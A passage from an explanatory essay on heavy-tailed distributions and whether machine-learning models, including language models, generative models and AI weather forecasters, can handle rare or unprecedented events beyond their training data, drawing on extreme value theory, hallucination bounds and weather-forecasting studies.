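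The answer depends heavily on γ, however. With σ held at 10, it changes as follows:

| γ | Kind of tail | Chance that a storm exceeds 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | heavy, α = 2.5 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.2 | heavy, α = 5 | 1 in 4,900 |
| 0 | exponential | 1 in 440,000 |
| −0.1 | bounded at 200 | none |

With only 50 storms above the threshold, the standard error of γ is about 0.17, so all four values are within two standard errors of the estimate. *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (2025) finds the same sensitivity in climate-simulation data and fixes γ at zero to avoid it. This makes the answer stable, but far too optimistic if the true tail is heavy.

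The method can also fail outright if no threshold is both high enough for the formula to hold and low enough to leave some data above it. *Extended Generalised Pareto Models for Tail Estimation* (2011) warns that the observed range may contain no such threshold. According to *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026), a threshold that gives a good fit to the available data may not extrapolate best.

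Rare events are even harder to learn when a system changes its behaviour. The blog post *Fat tails are weird* argues that real systems can follow a bell curve for years, until something from outside makes their parts move together, as when a bank fails and investors sell everything at once. In one of its simulations, the average of 80,000 independent random pixels closely follows a bell curve. Adding the same tiny random shift to every pixel produces averages six to ten standard deviations from the centre. The shift has a maximum, so the result isn't a heavy tail in the strict sense, but it shows how badly one can misjudge extremes by assuming independence. No formula fitted to data from before the shift would include it.

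This difficulty is greater for flexible models such as neural networks. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) explains that these models assume almost nothing about how the data arose, so they interpolate well but behave arbitrarily where there are no data. Any guarantee there requires an added assumption. Some of the methods the paper reviews assume that the tail follows the generalised Pareto formula, which they use to extrapolate, and let a flexible model learn how the tail depends on the circumstances. This works best for one quantity at a time. When several quantities can be extreme together, such as the levels of neighbouring rivers, no single formula covers all the ways their extremes can be related, and only the few largest observations provide information about that relationship.

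### The long tail of kinds

Casado defined "heavy-tailed" differently on The Cognitive Revolution. He said that if you draw an occurrence at random, it is probably a very rare one. This definition is meant for kinds of events. It does not fit sizes, because a random event in the Pareto example is probably small and ordinary. Even for kinds, whether it holds depends on whether you draw an occurrence or a kind.

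Suppose that there are a million kinds of search query and that the frequency of each is proportional to 1/rank. The second most common is then half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. This pattern is called Zipf's law, and word frequencies in many languages come close to it. The share of the top k kinds is

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000).

For k = 1,000 this is about 7.49/14.39, or 52%, so a randomly drawn search is slightly more likely than not to belong to the 1,000 most common kinds. If we instead list every kind once and draw from the list, the chance of getting one of those 1,000 is 0.1%.

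Casado noticed the difference, which is why he struck out the repetitions. But he also guessed that about 90% of all Google searches are common ones. This contradicts his definition, because a random search would then usually be a common one. An earlier essay, *Taming the Tail* (Casado and Bornstein, 2020), is less careful. It reports that 70% of search keywords get fewer than 100 searches a month, then says that most of the work in such a system lies in the tail if every query takes equal work. But those keywords may account for a much smaller share of searches.

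Whether to count occurrences or kinds depends on the purpose. Casado gives the example of a start-up whose chatbot answers 90% of requests to an IT help desk. Most of these are password resets, and people still have to handle half of the distinct kinds of request. A customer who pays per request would count occurrences, while an engineer who has to write a separate solution for each kind of problem would count kinds and find the chatbot much less impressive.

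However, the engineer's count assumes that each kind needs its own solution. "Weather in Utrecht" and "weather in Ghent" are both rare queries, but a system that has learned to combine "weather in" with the name of a town doesn't need an example of each. The length of the tail for a given model therefore depends on which cases it has learned to treat as the same. Rare cases are hardest to learn when they have nothing in common with frequent ones.

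### The chance that the next case is new

One can estimate how much of the tail a dataset has missed without knowing how many kinds exist. Let p_i be the probability of kind i. After N draws, kind i is still unseen with probability (1 − p_i)^N, so the expected probability that the next draw is of a new kind is

Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^N.

The expected number of kinds that occur exactly once in N draws is Σ N p_i (1 − p_i)^(N−1). Dividing by N gives Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(N−1), the chance that the next draw is new after N − 1 draws. When N is large, this is almost the same as the chance after N draws, so the fraction of draws whose kind has occurred only once estimates the chance that the next draw will be new. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Intuitively, a draw removed at random from the dataset would be new to the rest exactly when its kind occurs only once in the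 full dataset.

In the example with a million kinds, a dataset of a million draws would contain about 217,000 kinds, of which 150,000 (69%) would have occurred only once. The chance that the next query is of a new kind is much lower, at 15%, which is the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of draws. After ten million draws, it falls to 2.6%. Enough data would eventually include every kind in this example, but not if new kinds kept appearing.

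### Facts seen once

The Good–Turing estimate gives a lower bound on how often language models make certain errors. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) consider arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. They assume that the training data contain no falsehoods, that false statements of this type vastly outnumber true ones, and that, given only the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

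The last condition concerns the model, which has to be calibrated. Roughly, if one groups statements by the probability that the model gives them, each group must occur in real text as often as the model generates it. Training to predict text pushes a model in this direction, as the coin example in the previous section illustrates. Under these conditions, with high probability,

hallucination rate ≥ fraction of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small terms.

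Real text contains true statements that were missing from the training data, and the Good–Turing estimate approximates how often they appear. A calibrated model has to give unseen statements about the same total probability. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. If half of the posts about people's lunches contain a fact that occurs only once in the training data, the model will be wrong in about half of the lunch posts it generates.

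*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to models that answer prompts and may say "I don't know". Suppose that 20% of the training examples about birthdays concern a person whose birthday appears only once. With a hundred million examples, the paper's formula gives a perfectly calibrated model an error rate of at least 18%. The paper also proves that some calibrated model has an error rate of about 20%, so the 18% bound is close to the lowest rate such a model can achieve.

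This is the strongest mathematical support for Casado's view of the tail, but it covers much less than he claimed. It does not apply to arithmetic or other rule-based tasks, and it gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times. It also does not apply to a model that gives up calibration. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database and a calculator could answer the questions those tools cover, say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which are trained only to predict text. They attribute its persistence after further training partly to how developers test models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, only one gave any credit for answering "I don't know".

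One version of the original bound became uninformative for very large datasets, which left open the possibility that enough data could remove the problem. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) rule this out under certain assumptions. They call the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data its innovation rate, and prove that a model with a positive innovation rate will almost certainly hallucinate, however much data it has seen. Because of its assumptions, this result does not show that models cannot go beyond their data. As in the original theorem, nothing may distinguish true unseen statements from false ones. The framework also counts as a fact only what the source of the training data could have produced, so a correct discovery that the source would never contain counts as a hallucination.

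Most rare facts that people ask about do appear somewhere in the training data, and for these the limit is the model's memory. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy on rare facts rises by a roughly constant amount each time a model's size is multiplied by a given factor. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on obscure questions with several verified answers. The smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 2 billion parameters, gave none of the answers 81% of the time, while the largest, with 397 billion, gave none 8.5% of the time. For the three strongest models tested, the rate was below 3%. Models gave complete answers much less often, and the best model with openly available parameters did so 52% of the time. Larger models thus recall more of the rare facts that people have written down. Earlier work reviewed in *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that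 looking the answer up still works better than memory for the least popular subjects.

### What the tail can teach

A heavy tail can also lead a model to learn something more useful than the facts in the tail. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small transformers on handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence showed eight characters with their labels and then a ninth character to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could succeed by memorising the labels. In some sequences, which they called bursty, the ninth character had also appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could instead look back and copy its label.

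They then tested the models on characters that had never appeared in training. Each test showed four examples of each of two new characters, labelled 0 or 1 at random, and asked for the label of another example, so memorised labels could not help. The models did well only if their training data had been bursty and had contained many rare characters, and they improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800. Memorising labels worked during training when there were few characters, but not when there were thousands of rare ones, so the models learned to use the examples they were shown.

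This usually made the model's memory worse. When character frequencies followed Zipf's law, however, one model could both remember the ten most common characters and learn new ones from the prompt. It never memorised the rare characters, and its accuracy on them stayed at chance. Casado is therefore right that the model failed to retain the tail, but training on the tail gave it a method for dealing with characters it had never seen. Recurrent networks, an older design, did not learn the method from the same data. The new characters were still handwritten characters, and the task had only two possible answers, so the experiment does not show that a model can cope with every kind of novelty.

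Later work has found limits to the benefit. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, note that in-context learning can fade as training continues and that too much skew harms it. They themselves study tasks defined by numbers, such as regression coefficients, and vary how heavy-tailed those numbers are in training. Heavier tails make a model better at identifying an unusual task from examples. The Bayesian view of prompts suggests why. A bell curve gives almost no prior probability to a coefficient of 6, whereas a common heavy-tailed alternative (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) makes it some 360,000 times more likely, so a few examples can be enough for the model to infer such a coefficient. The drawback is that a small training set contains too few extreme tasks, so the model generalises worse.

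Something similar seems to hold for methods of reasoning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) examines fine-tuning, in which a trained model learns further from worked solutions. Whether the model generalised depended on how many of the rarer methods those solutions covered. When they covered more, the model used the rarer methods more often on general reasoning tests and solved more questions with them.

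## Can a generative model produce extremes as often as the world does?

Insurers and forecasters often want a model to generate thousands of possible storms or trading days instead of a single prediction. Such a generative model is useful for judging risk only if it produces extremes about as often as they occur in reality. The usual designs produce too few, for a reason that has little to do with their training data.

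### From noise to samples

Most generative models of numerical data start from noise. The program draws a list of random numbers z from a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian (bell curve), and a neural network f turns them into a sample, x = f(z). The designs differ mainly in how developers train f. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), f learns to produce samples that a second function cannot distinguish from real data. A normalising flow uses an invertible f, so developers can calculate the probability of each real example and adjust f to raise it. A diffusion model turns noise into a sample by removing a little noise at each of many steps.

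Suppose that f has a slope of at most L, so that moving z by one unit never moves x by more than L. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, a standard theorem limits the chance that x lands more than t from its mean to at most

2 exp(−t² / 2L²).

For L = 10 and t = 100, this is about 4 in 10^22. With a slope of ten, z has to be about ten standard deviations out to move x by 100, which almost never happens under a normal distribution. Under a Pareto law with α = 2 and a smallest value of 1, the chance of exceeding 100 is about 1 in 10,000.

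Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues (2019), in *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows*, proved more generally that a map of bounded slope cannot turn any light-tailed noise into heavy-tailed output. Huster, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Pareto GAN*, showed that a network built from straight-line pieces, as many are, becomes a single straight line far enough out, so it only shifts and stretches the tail of the noise. Noise with a limited range is even worse. When they trained a GAN with such noise on very heavy-tailed data, every sample it generated lay between −15 and 15.

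In the far tail, then, the noise and the architecture determine the shape of the output distribution, and the training data affect little more than its scale. "Distribution in, distribution out" holds there if the distribution going in is taken to be the noise, which is not what Casado meant.

But L can be large. Jaini and colleagues show that the slope needed at any point is the probability density of the noise there divided by the density of the target at the corresponding point. For the Pareto law above, the slope is about 200 at x = 100 and 2,500 at x = 1,000. A network whose slope can reach 200 could match the law exactly up to 100, which is about as far as 10,000 observations usually extend. If its slope then stayed at 200, the network would still fit the data almost perfectly, but it would produce a value above 1,000 only about once in 10^16 samples, while the true rate is one in a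 million.

### Building in the tail

The obvious remedy is to start from heavy-tailed noise. In the tail-adaptive flows of Jaini and colleagues, the noise follows the heavy-tailed Student's t distribution, and training adjusts its tail weight along with the network. In a test on 10,000 samples from a heavy-tailed distribution in two dimensions, Gaussian noise produced output with the same tail weight as the noise, even with a deeper network. With adjustable noise, the output nearly matched the target. Changing the map from noise to output can also work, since flows built from higher-order polynomials, whose slope has no limit, learned the heavy tail from Gaussian noise.

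The variables in a real dataset often have different tails. *Fat-Tailed Variational Inference with Anisotropic Tail Adaptive Flows* (2022) proves that noise with equally heavy tails in every direction produces output with the same property if the map from noise to output and its inverse both have bounded slope. A model of rainfall and temperature together may therefore need noise with different tails for each.

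Huster and colleagues handle this by estimating a tail exponent for each variable from the training data. Their noise follows the generalised Pareto formula from the previous section, and a final power transformation gives each output its own exponent. They also had to change the training, because the usual measures of distance between distributions can be infinite when the tails are very heavy. On artificial data with 1,000 variables, heavy-tailed noise with the usual measure had a larger tail error (197) than Gaussian noise (132). The error fell to 28 with a measure that stays finite.

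In *Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models*, Pandey, Pathak and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models with Student's t noise to predict American weather fields an hour ahead. The heavier-tailed noise improved the tails of the forecasts, but the setting that gave the best tails for vertical wind also raised the typical error from 0.664 to 0.734. *Adapting Noise to Data* (2025) lets the model learn the noise distribution and tests this approach on precipitation.

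| Source | Measure | Gaussian noise | Heavy-tailed or learned noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaini and colleagues | Tail weight of the output (target 0.81) | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Huster and colleagues | Tail error for the time between keystrokes | 59.5 | 21.1 |
| Pandey and colleagues | Tail mismatch for liquid water in the air | 0.715 | 0.419 |
| *Adapting Noise to Data* | Relative error in the frequency of the top 0.1% of values | 0.969 | 0.755 |

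With learned noise, the model's error in the size of the most extreme values fell from 0.25 to 0.06, but the frequency it gave them was still wrong by about three quarters (last row).

A newer method keeps the Gaussian noise and transforms the data. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (Pachebat, 2026) takes roughly the logarithm of each heavy-tailed variable, trains an ordinary model on the result and reverses the transformation afterwards. The logarithm of a Pareto quantity follows an exponential distribution, which is much easier to produce from Gaussian noise. In the example above, the network now needs a slope of only about 2.0 at x = 100 and 2.5 at x = 1,000. In tests on artificial data with 100 variables and α = 1.5, 2% of the new method's training runs failed badly, compared with 46% to 59% for three earlier methods designed for heavy tails. The earlier methods were slightly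 better at reproducing which variables are extreme together.

The slope limit still applies when the model uses the logarithm, but it takes effect at larger values. Huster and colleagues point out that exponentiating an output with Gaussian tails gives lognormal tails, which eventually fall faster than any power law. If the slope in the example stopped growing at x = 100, values above 1,000 would occur about half as often as they should, and values above 10,000 about a thirteenth as often. That error is serious for an insurer, but far smaller than the factor of ten billion without the logarithm.

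All these remedies add an assumption that does not come from the data. Student's t and the noise that Huster and colleagues use have power-law tails by construction, and Pachebat's method produces a lognormal far tail. Even when the noise is learned, no observations constrain it beyond the largest one. The river gauge had the same problem, since 50 storms were too few to distinguish a heavy tail from a bounded one.

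A model with a good assumption can still generalize well beyond its data, which "distribution in, distribution out" would rule out if taken literally. Huster and colleagues trained on less than a tenth of each of four real datasets and tested on most of the rest, which contained more extreme events than the training data. Their model had the smallest tail error on all four, so it produced extremes outside its training sample at closer to their real frequency than the other models did.

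### The argument from non-Gaussian outputs

In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025) argue that a network's ability to reshape a distribution also makes its errors hard to reduce. A network that only turned Gaussian inputs into Gaussian outputs could learn very little, so learning depends on producing non-Gaussian outputs. In complex systems, non-Gaussian fluctuations often have heavy tails, and heavy-tailed quantities take far more data to estimate. Coveney and Succi conclude that a language model's errors will shrink only very slowly as the model grows.

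They find support in scaling laws, which describe how a language model's loss falls as developers add parameters, data or computing power. In the measurements they use, the loss is proportional to the amount of data raised to a power of about −0.1. If loss is the same as error, reducing the error tenfold takes 10^10 times as much data. For computing power, the exponent is about −0.05, so the same reduction takes 10^20 times as much. A conventional simulation that averages random samples needs only 100 times as many samples to reduce its error tenfold.

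The argument is weakest where it moves from non-Gaussian outputs to heavy-tailed ones. A network of bounded slope can turn Gaussian inputs into outputs with two peaks or a strong skew, but the tails will still be light. In Coveney and Succi's worked example, every output lies between −1 and 1. They concede that non-Gaussian outputs need not be heavy-tailed, and that the functions most transformers use protect against long tails. The generators above had the opposite problem, producing too few extremes.

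The paper's numerical example also contains a mistake. According to the paper, a Cauchy distribution, which is very heavy-tailed, takes 10,000 times as many samples as a bell curve for the same accuracy when it is cut off at 100. The calculation leaves out a fourth root that the paper's own definition requires. With the root included, the same method gives a factor of about four. Heavy tails can slow learning drastically, as the case of α = 1.1 in the previous section showed, but this example doesn't demonstrate it.

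A small scaling exponent can arise without heavy-tailed errors. Averaging such errors would give an exponent of −0.1 only if their tail exponent were about 1.1, and Coveney and Succi do not measure the tail exponent. The same scaling would arise if the data contained many rare kinds of case. Suppose the frequency of each kind is proportional to 1/rank^1.11, close to Zipf's law, and a model handles a kind correctly once it has seen it. After N examples, the model has seen most kinds more common than about 1 in N, and the share of cases whose kind is still new to it falls roughly as N^(−0.1). The small exponent then comes from the variety of the data, and each individual error can be of ordinary size.

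Progress would take just as many resources on this account if loss were error. But part of the loss is the entropy of the text, which no model can remove. If the loss is 2.0 and the entropy is 1.7, halving the avoidable part means lowering the loss to 1.85, which takes about 2.2 times as much data at an exponent of −0.1. Halving the whole loss would take about 1,000 times as much data at that exponent, but it is impossible because the loss cannot fall below the entropy. Coveney and Succi acknowledge that loss is not quite the same as error, and that many slight mispredictions of the next word do no harm.

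They also cite Calude and Longo's result that large datasets contain many spurious correlations simply because they are large. This is a reason to test models on text they have not seen, where spurious correlations stop helping. The result does not by itself explain the size of the exponent.

Coveney and Succi's argument still holds as a warning about relying on scale alone for very high accuracy. They suggest getting around this problem by having a language model propose candidates and another program evaluate them. The reliability of the result then depends mostly on the evaluator.

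### Language models as random-number generators

The slope theorem still allows a language model to sample a heavy tail, because the model writes numbers digit by digit. If the chance of adding another digit is always 1 in 100, each tenfold increase in size is 100 times rarer, which is a power law with α = 2.

In practice, language models sample badly even from simple distributions. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models 448 tasks that each called for one random outcome. Some tasks named a distribution, such as a Poisson distribution with a mean of 18. Others described a situation or showed a short program and asked for a possible result. The study ran each task 100 separate times per model and compared the answers with 10,000 draws from the true distribution.

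The test is lenient, because a model fails only if the share of its answers below some value is off by more than about 22 percentage points. A model that left out the largest tenth of outcomes would usually pass. Python's random-number generator passed every task, but the best language model, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Super, passed only 33% of them. GPT-5.4 passed 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 5%.

The models failed more often because they repeated a few plausible answers than because the distributions had heavy tails. Averaged over the models, the pass rate was 1.7% for the Fréchet distribution and 7.0% for the Pareto, both heavy-tailed. But it was 14.8% for Student's t, which also has heavy tails, compared with 13.0% for the bell curve and only 4.8% for the beta distribution, which is confined to the range from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 98% of the tasks when it gave only two answers to each.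 When it gave 100, it passed about 10% of the tasks with narrow distributions and 0.5% of those with wide ones.

These failures are consistent with the proof that training pushes a model toward its data's distribution, which here means the distribution of text that follows a given prompt. Online, people often answer a request for a random number with their favourite number. Later training also seems to make models worse at these tasks. Abaskohi and colleagues compared three small base models with versions trained further to follow instructions, and in each pair the base model passed more tasks. The base version of the smallest Llama 3.2 model passed 11.3%, while the further-trained version passed 2.8%. Since even the base models failed more than four fifths of the time, the benchmark is good evidence that language models can describe randomness better than they can produce it, but weaker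 evidence that they fall short of their own training data.

Simple changes help somewhat. On the text and programming tasks, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.2 increased Nemotron's pass rate from about 5% to 40%. Asking it for ten numbers at a time raised its score from 35% to 52%, probably because it could take the earlier numbers into account. A better option, for a model that can run programs, is to call Python's random number generator.

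### Training on generated data

Lost extremes matter more when developers train new models on the output of old ones. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues called the result model collapse, in which the tails of the original distribution disappear first. The tails can disappear even if every model copies its training data perfectly.

Suppose one type of event makes up 1 in 10,000 cases, and the first model learns from 10,000 real examples. There is about a 37% chance that none of those examples includes it. If so, the model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model that learns only from generated data can recover it. If each model generates 10,000 examples to train the next, the chance that the event has disappeared rises to about 84% by the tenth training set. For an event that makes up 1 in 100 cases, that chance is only about 3 in 100 million. Models that already underproduce rare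 cases, as many in UnpredictaBench do, would lose them sooner.

Keeping the real data prevents most of this damage. If every later training set also includes the original 10,000 examples, a rare kind can be lost only if it was missing from them, so the chance of losing it stays at 37% however many generations follow. Only new real data can restore a kind that the original sample missed. The frequency of a kind that was present can still drift, but if developers keep all earlier data and add 10,000 generated examples each time, the typical error in that frequency never exceeds about 1.3 times the error in the real sample.

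## Can AI weather models forecast extremes they were not trained on?

Weather is probably the best natural test of Casado's claim. The atmosphere is chaotic and produces many kinds of extremes, and new records keep occurring. Decades of consistent data let researchers say in advance which events lie outside a model's training data. Researchers can also compare learned models with physics-based models, which calculate the weather from equations that still hold when a record is broken. If learned models fail on unprecedented weather that physics-based models forecast well, the cause must be how they learn, not the unpredictability of the weather.

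### How a learned weather model works

FourCastNet, one of the first learned models to cover the whole globe, describes the atmosphere by 20 variables, such as wind and pressure, on a grid with points a quarter of a degree apart. A neural network M with parameters θ turns the current state x(t) into an estimate of the state six hours later:

x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ).

The program then feeds the result back in, and twenty such steps make a five-day forecast. The network contains no equations of motion. Its developers adjust θ to reduce the error, usually the squared error, on past weather from ERA5. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made this reconstruction of the global atmosphere by combining observations with a physics-based model. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that learned models therefore still rely on physics-based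 ones for their training data, and generally for their starting conditions too.

Learned models now usually forecast ordinary weather better than physics-based models do. Google DeepMind's GenCast beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 targets, according to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, a review by Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026). But these scores are averages over the globe and all days, so extremes hardly affect them.

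### Removing the strongest cyclones

A gray swan is an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created gray swans artificially by deleting the strongest tropical cyclones from FourCastNet's training data. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so the researchers removed every moment between 1979 and 2015 when the pressure was below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. For comparison, they made a second dataset of the same size by deleting other moments at random and keeping all the strong cyclones. They trained five networks on each dataset and five on the full data, then tested them on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023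 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

The networks that had strong cyclones in their training data predicted the test storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength. The networks trained without strong cyclones predicted ordinary weather and the storms' tracks about as well, but the storm pressures they predicted barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, they predicted a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, and nothing in the forecast indicated that it was unreliable.

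The reduced data still contained pressures below 988 hPa, because strong cyclones outside the tropics also reach them. But those storms get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get it from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. Pressure and wind are also related differently in the two types of storm. Training on cyclones from outside the tropics therefore did not help the model with tropical ones. The range of a single variable is a poor measure of whether an event is new to a model.

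Training on strong cyclones from one ocean helped the networks forecast them in another. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data only for the western Pacific, or only for the North Atlantic, the networks still forecast that storms there would intensify, and many of the forecast pressures fell well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, these networks did about as well as those trained on the full data.

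One might suspect that the failures came from bad physics. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds of a tropical cyclone nearly satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where the left side is the inward pull of the pressure gradient (g is gravity, and Z the height of a surface of constant pressure at distance r from the centre), V is the wind speed and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. ERA5's cyclones satisfy this equation. FourCastNet's cyclones violated it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, but they did so about as badly when the training data included strong cyclones as when they did not. The missing examples, and not the missing balance, explain the difference between the forecasts.

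This is good evidence for the middle version of Casado's claim, since the researchers fixed the measure of novelty beforehand. However, their filter may have exaggerated the failure. They also had to delete the two time steps before each moment below 988 hPa, so storms in the remaining data approached that pressure but never fell below it. A network that had learned these data perfectly would predict that a storm at 990 hPa would stop strengthening. Real records also have a strongest storm, but they don't contain an artificial limit at which hundreds of storms seem to stop strengthening. The experiment also tested only one first-generation model.

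### Rain in Dubai

The extreme rain that flooded the United Arab Emirates in April 2024 provided a natural experiment. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier) reports 259.5 mm in 24 hours at the wettest station and 144 mm, about a year and a half's worth, at Dubai Airport. ERA5's figures are lower because they are averages over large areas. Its peak for a 100 by 100 km box around Dubai was 60 mm in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 mm for that box in the models' training data.

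*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined three learned models' forecasts of the storm. Five days ahead, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS both predicted more than 50 mm of rain. GraphCast predicted more than 40 mm eight days ahead. The third model, FuXi, predicted only about 25 mm five days ahead, but 44 mm the day before. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm well.

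A learned model could have forecast the Dubai rain by extrapolating from weaker storms nearby, or by drawing on equally strong storms of the same kind elsewhere, which Sun and colleagues call translocation. The rain came from a type of cyclone common outside the tropics. In the training data, storms of that type between 20 and 50 degrees north had produced up to 126 mm in 12 hours. The event was therefore well within the distribution for the hemisphere, although it was far outside the distribution for Dubai.

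To find out which it was, they trained GraphCast further on altered data in which no storm of this type outside the Dubai area produced more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours. They left the data for Dubai unchanged. The new model forecast less rain for Dubai, just above 30 mm, but still predicted the winds and pressures correctly. Its accuracy on 72 other dates hardly changed.

This shows that GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai depends on what storms did elsewhere. It is weaker evidence for the paper's further conclusion that the model cannot extrapolate. Besides leaving out heavy rain, the altered data paired the winds and moisture of a very wet storm with only 30 mm of rain, and a model that learned this relation correctly would apply it to Dubai too. Deleting the wet storms entirely would have been a fairer test, but it would have required training GraphCast from scratch, which was too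 expensive.

Casado's argument depends on the premise that what a model learns in one part of the world does not carry over to another, and translocation contradicts it. Translocation also shows that whether a storm counts as unprecedented depends on which records it is compared with. A place with only a few decades of records can have many storms that are unprecedented there but similar to storms recorded elsewhere, and a learned model may be able to forecast most of them.

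Learned models can also underpredict events no more extreme than those in their training data. In the five wettest storms of this type from 2020 to 2023, 90 to 100 mm fell in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, even though its training data contained a storm with 126 mm. Smoothing is part of the reason. Neural networks learn broad patterns more easily than fine ones, and squared error counts a slightly misplaced band of rain twice, once where rain was forecast but did not fall and once where it fell but was not forecast. A blurred forecast therefore scores better, but it lacks the peaks. FuXi's two forecasts for Dubai fit this explanation, because its forecasts become blurrier at longer lead times.

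*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei, predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but worse for the rare storms that turn suddenly.

### The dispute over records

Comparing models on a single event can mislead. Messori and colleagues' review cites two studies of the February 2021 freeze in Texas. One found that a learned model did worse than a physics-based one at longer lead times, while the other, which tested different models, found that the learned ones did better at several lead times. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, therefore examined every local record broken over land in 2020. They defined the record for each grid point and calendar month as the most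 extreme value in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Counting each grid point and time separately, they found 162,751 broken records for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind.

Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution run of its physics-based model. Across all days, the learned models mostly had smaller errors, but HRES did better on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The learned models also predicted too few records, and the further the weather went past the old record, the more they underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the forecasts behave as if there were a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. They suspected that probabilistic models would have the same problem.

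Two studies from October 2026 dispute this. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that the comparison was unfair because the learned models had been trained to minimize squared error. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes, given the information available to the model. If there is a 10% chance of 45 degrees tomorrow and a 90% chance of 35, the best forecast by this measure is 36, with an expected squared error of 9. A forecast of 35 would have an error of 10, and one of 45 an error of 90. If the record is 40 degrees, the forecast of 36 does not predict a new record, and it is nine degrees too low when 45 degrees arrives, even though it was calculated from the correct odds.

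This explains why the learned models predicted too few records, since a mean exceeds a threshold less often than the weather does. It also explains why they underestimated the largest records most. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a perfect forecast of the mean falls further short if one selects only the more extreme outcomes.

But it doesn't fully explain why HRES did better. Suppose each HRES forecast were drawn at random from the possible outcomes, with the correct probabilities. HRES would then predict 45 degrees a tenth of the time and so forecast the right number of records. But on the days that actually reached 45, its forecasts would still be nine degrees too low on average, and its typical error would be 9.5 degrees, slightly worse than the 9 degrees from forecasting the mean.

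Part of HRES's advantage on records came from the data used to check the forecasts. Zhang and colleagues checked the learned models against ERA5 but checked HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. This is common practice, but they had selected the records from ERA5. Selecting the highest values in a dataset also selects places where that dataset happens to be too high, and only the learned models had to match those values. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, using the same reference for all models. For heat and cold, the learned models had smaller errors two days ahead when the reference was ERA5, and HRES had smaller errors when it was the operational analysis. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records with either reference. This agrees with a check by Zhang and colleagues,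 who also found HRES ahead when they used the operational analysis for all models. The finding that HRES does better on records therefore holds up better for wind than for temperature.

### What probabilities change

A model does not have to predict the mean. GenCast and its successor WeatherNext 2 produce ensembles, sets of forecasts that together express the probabilities of different outcomes. GenCast is a diffusion model. WeatherNext 2 learns to minimise the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which for an ensemble with members X and an outcome Y is

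average of |X − Y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|,

where X and X′ are two different members. The first term rewards closeness to the outcome, and the second rewards spread. In the example with 35 and 45 degrees, an ensemble whose members all say 36 has an expected score of 1.8, and one whose members all say 35 has 1.0. An ensemble with a tenth of its members at 45 and the rest at 35 has 0.9, the lowest possible. Training on this score therefore favours keeping the extreme in the forecast.

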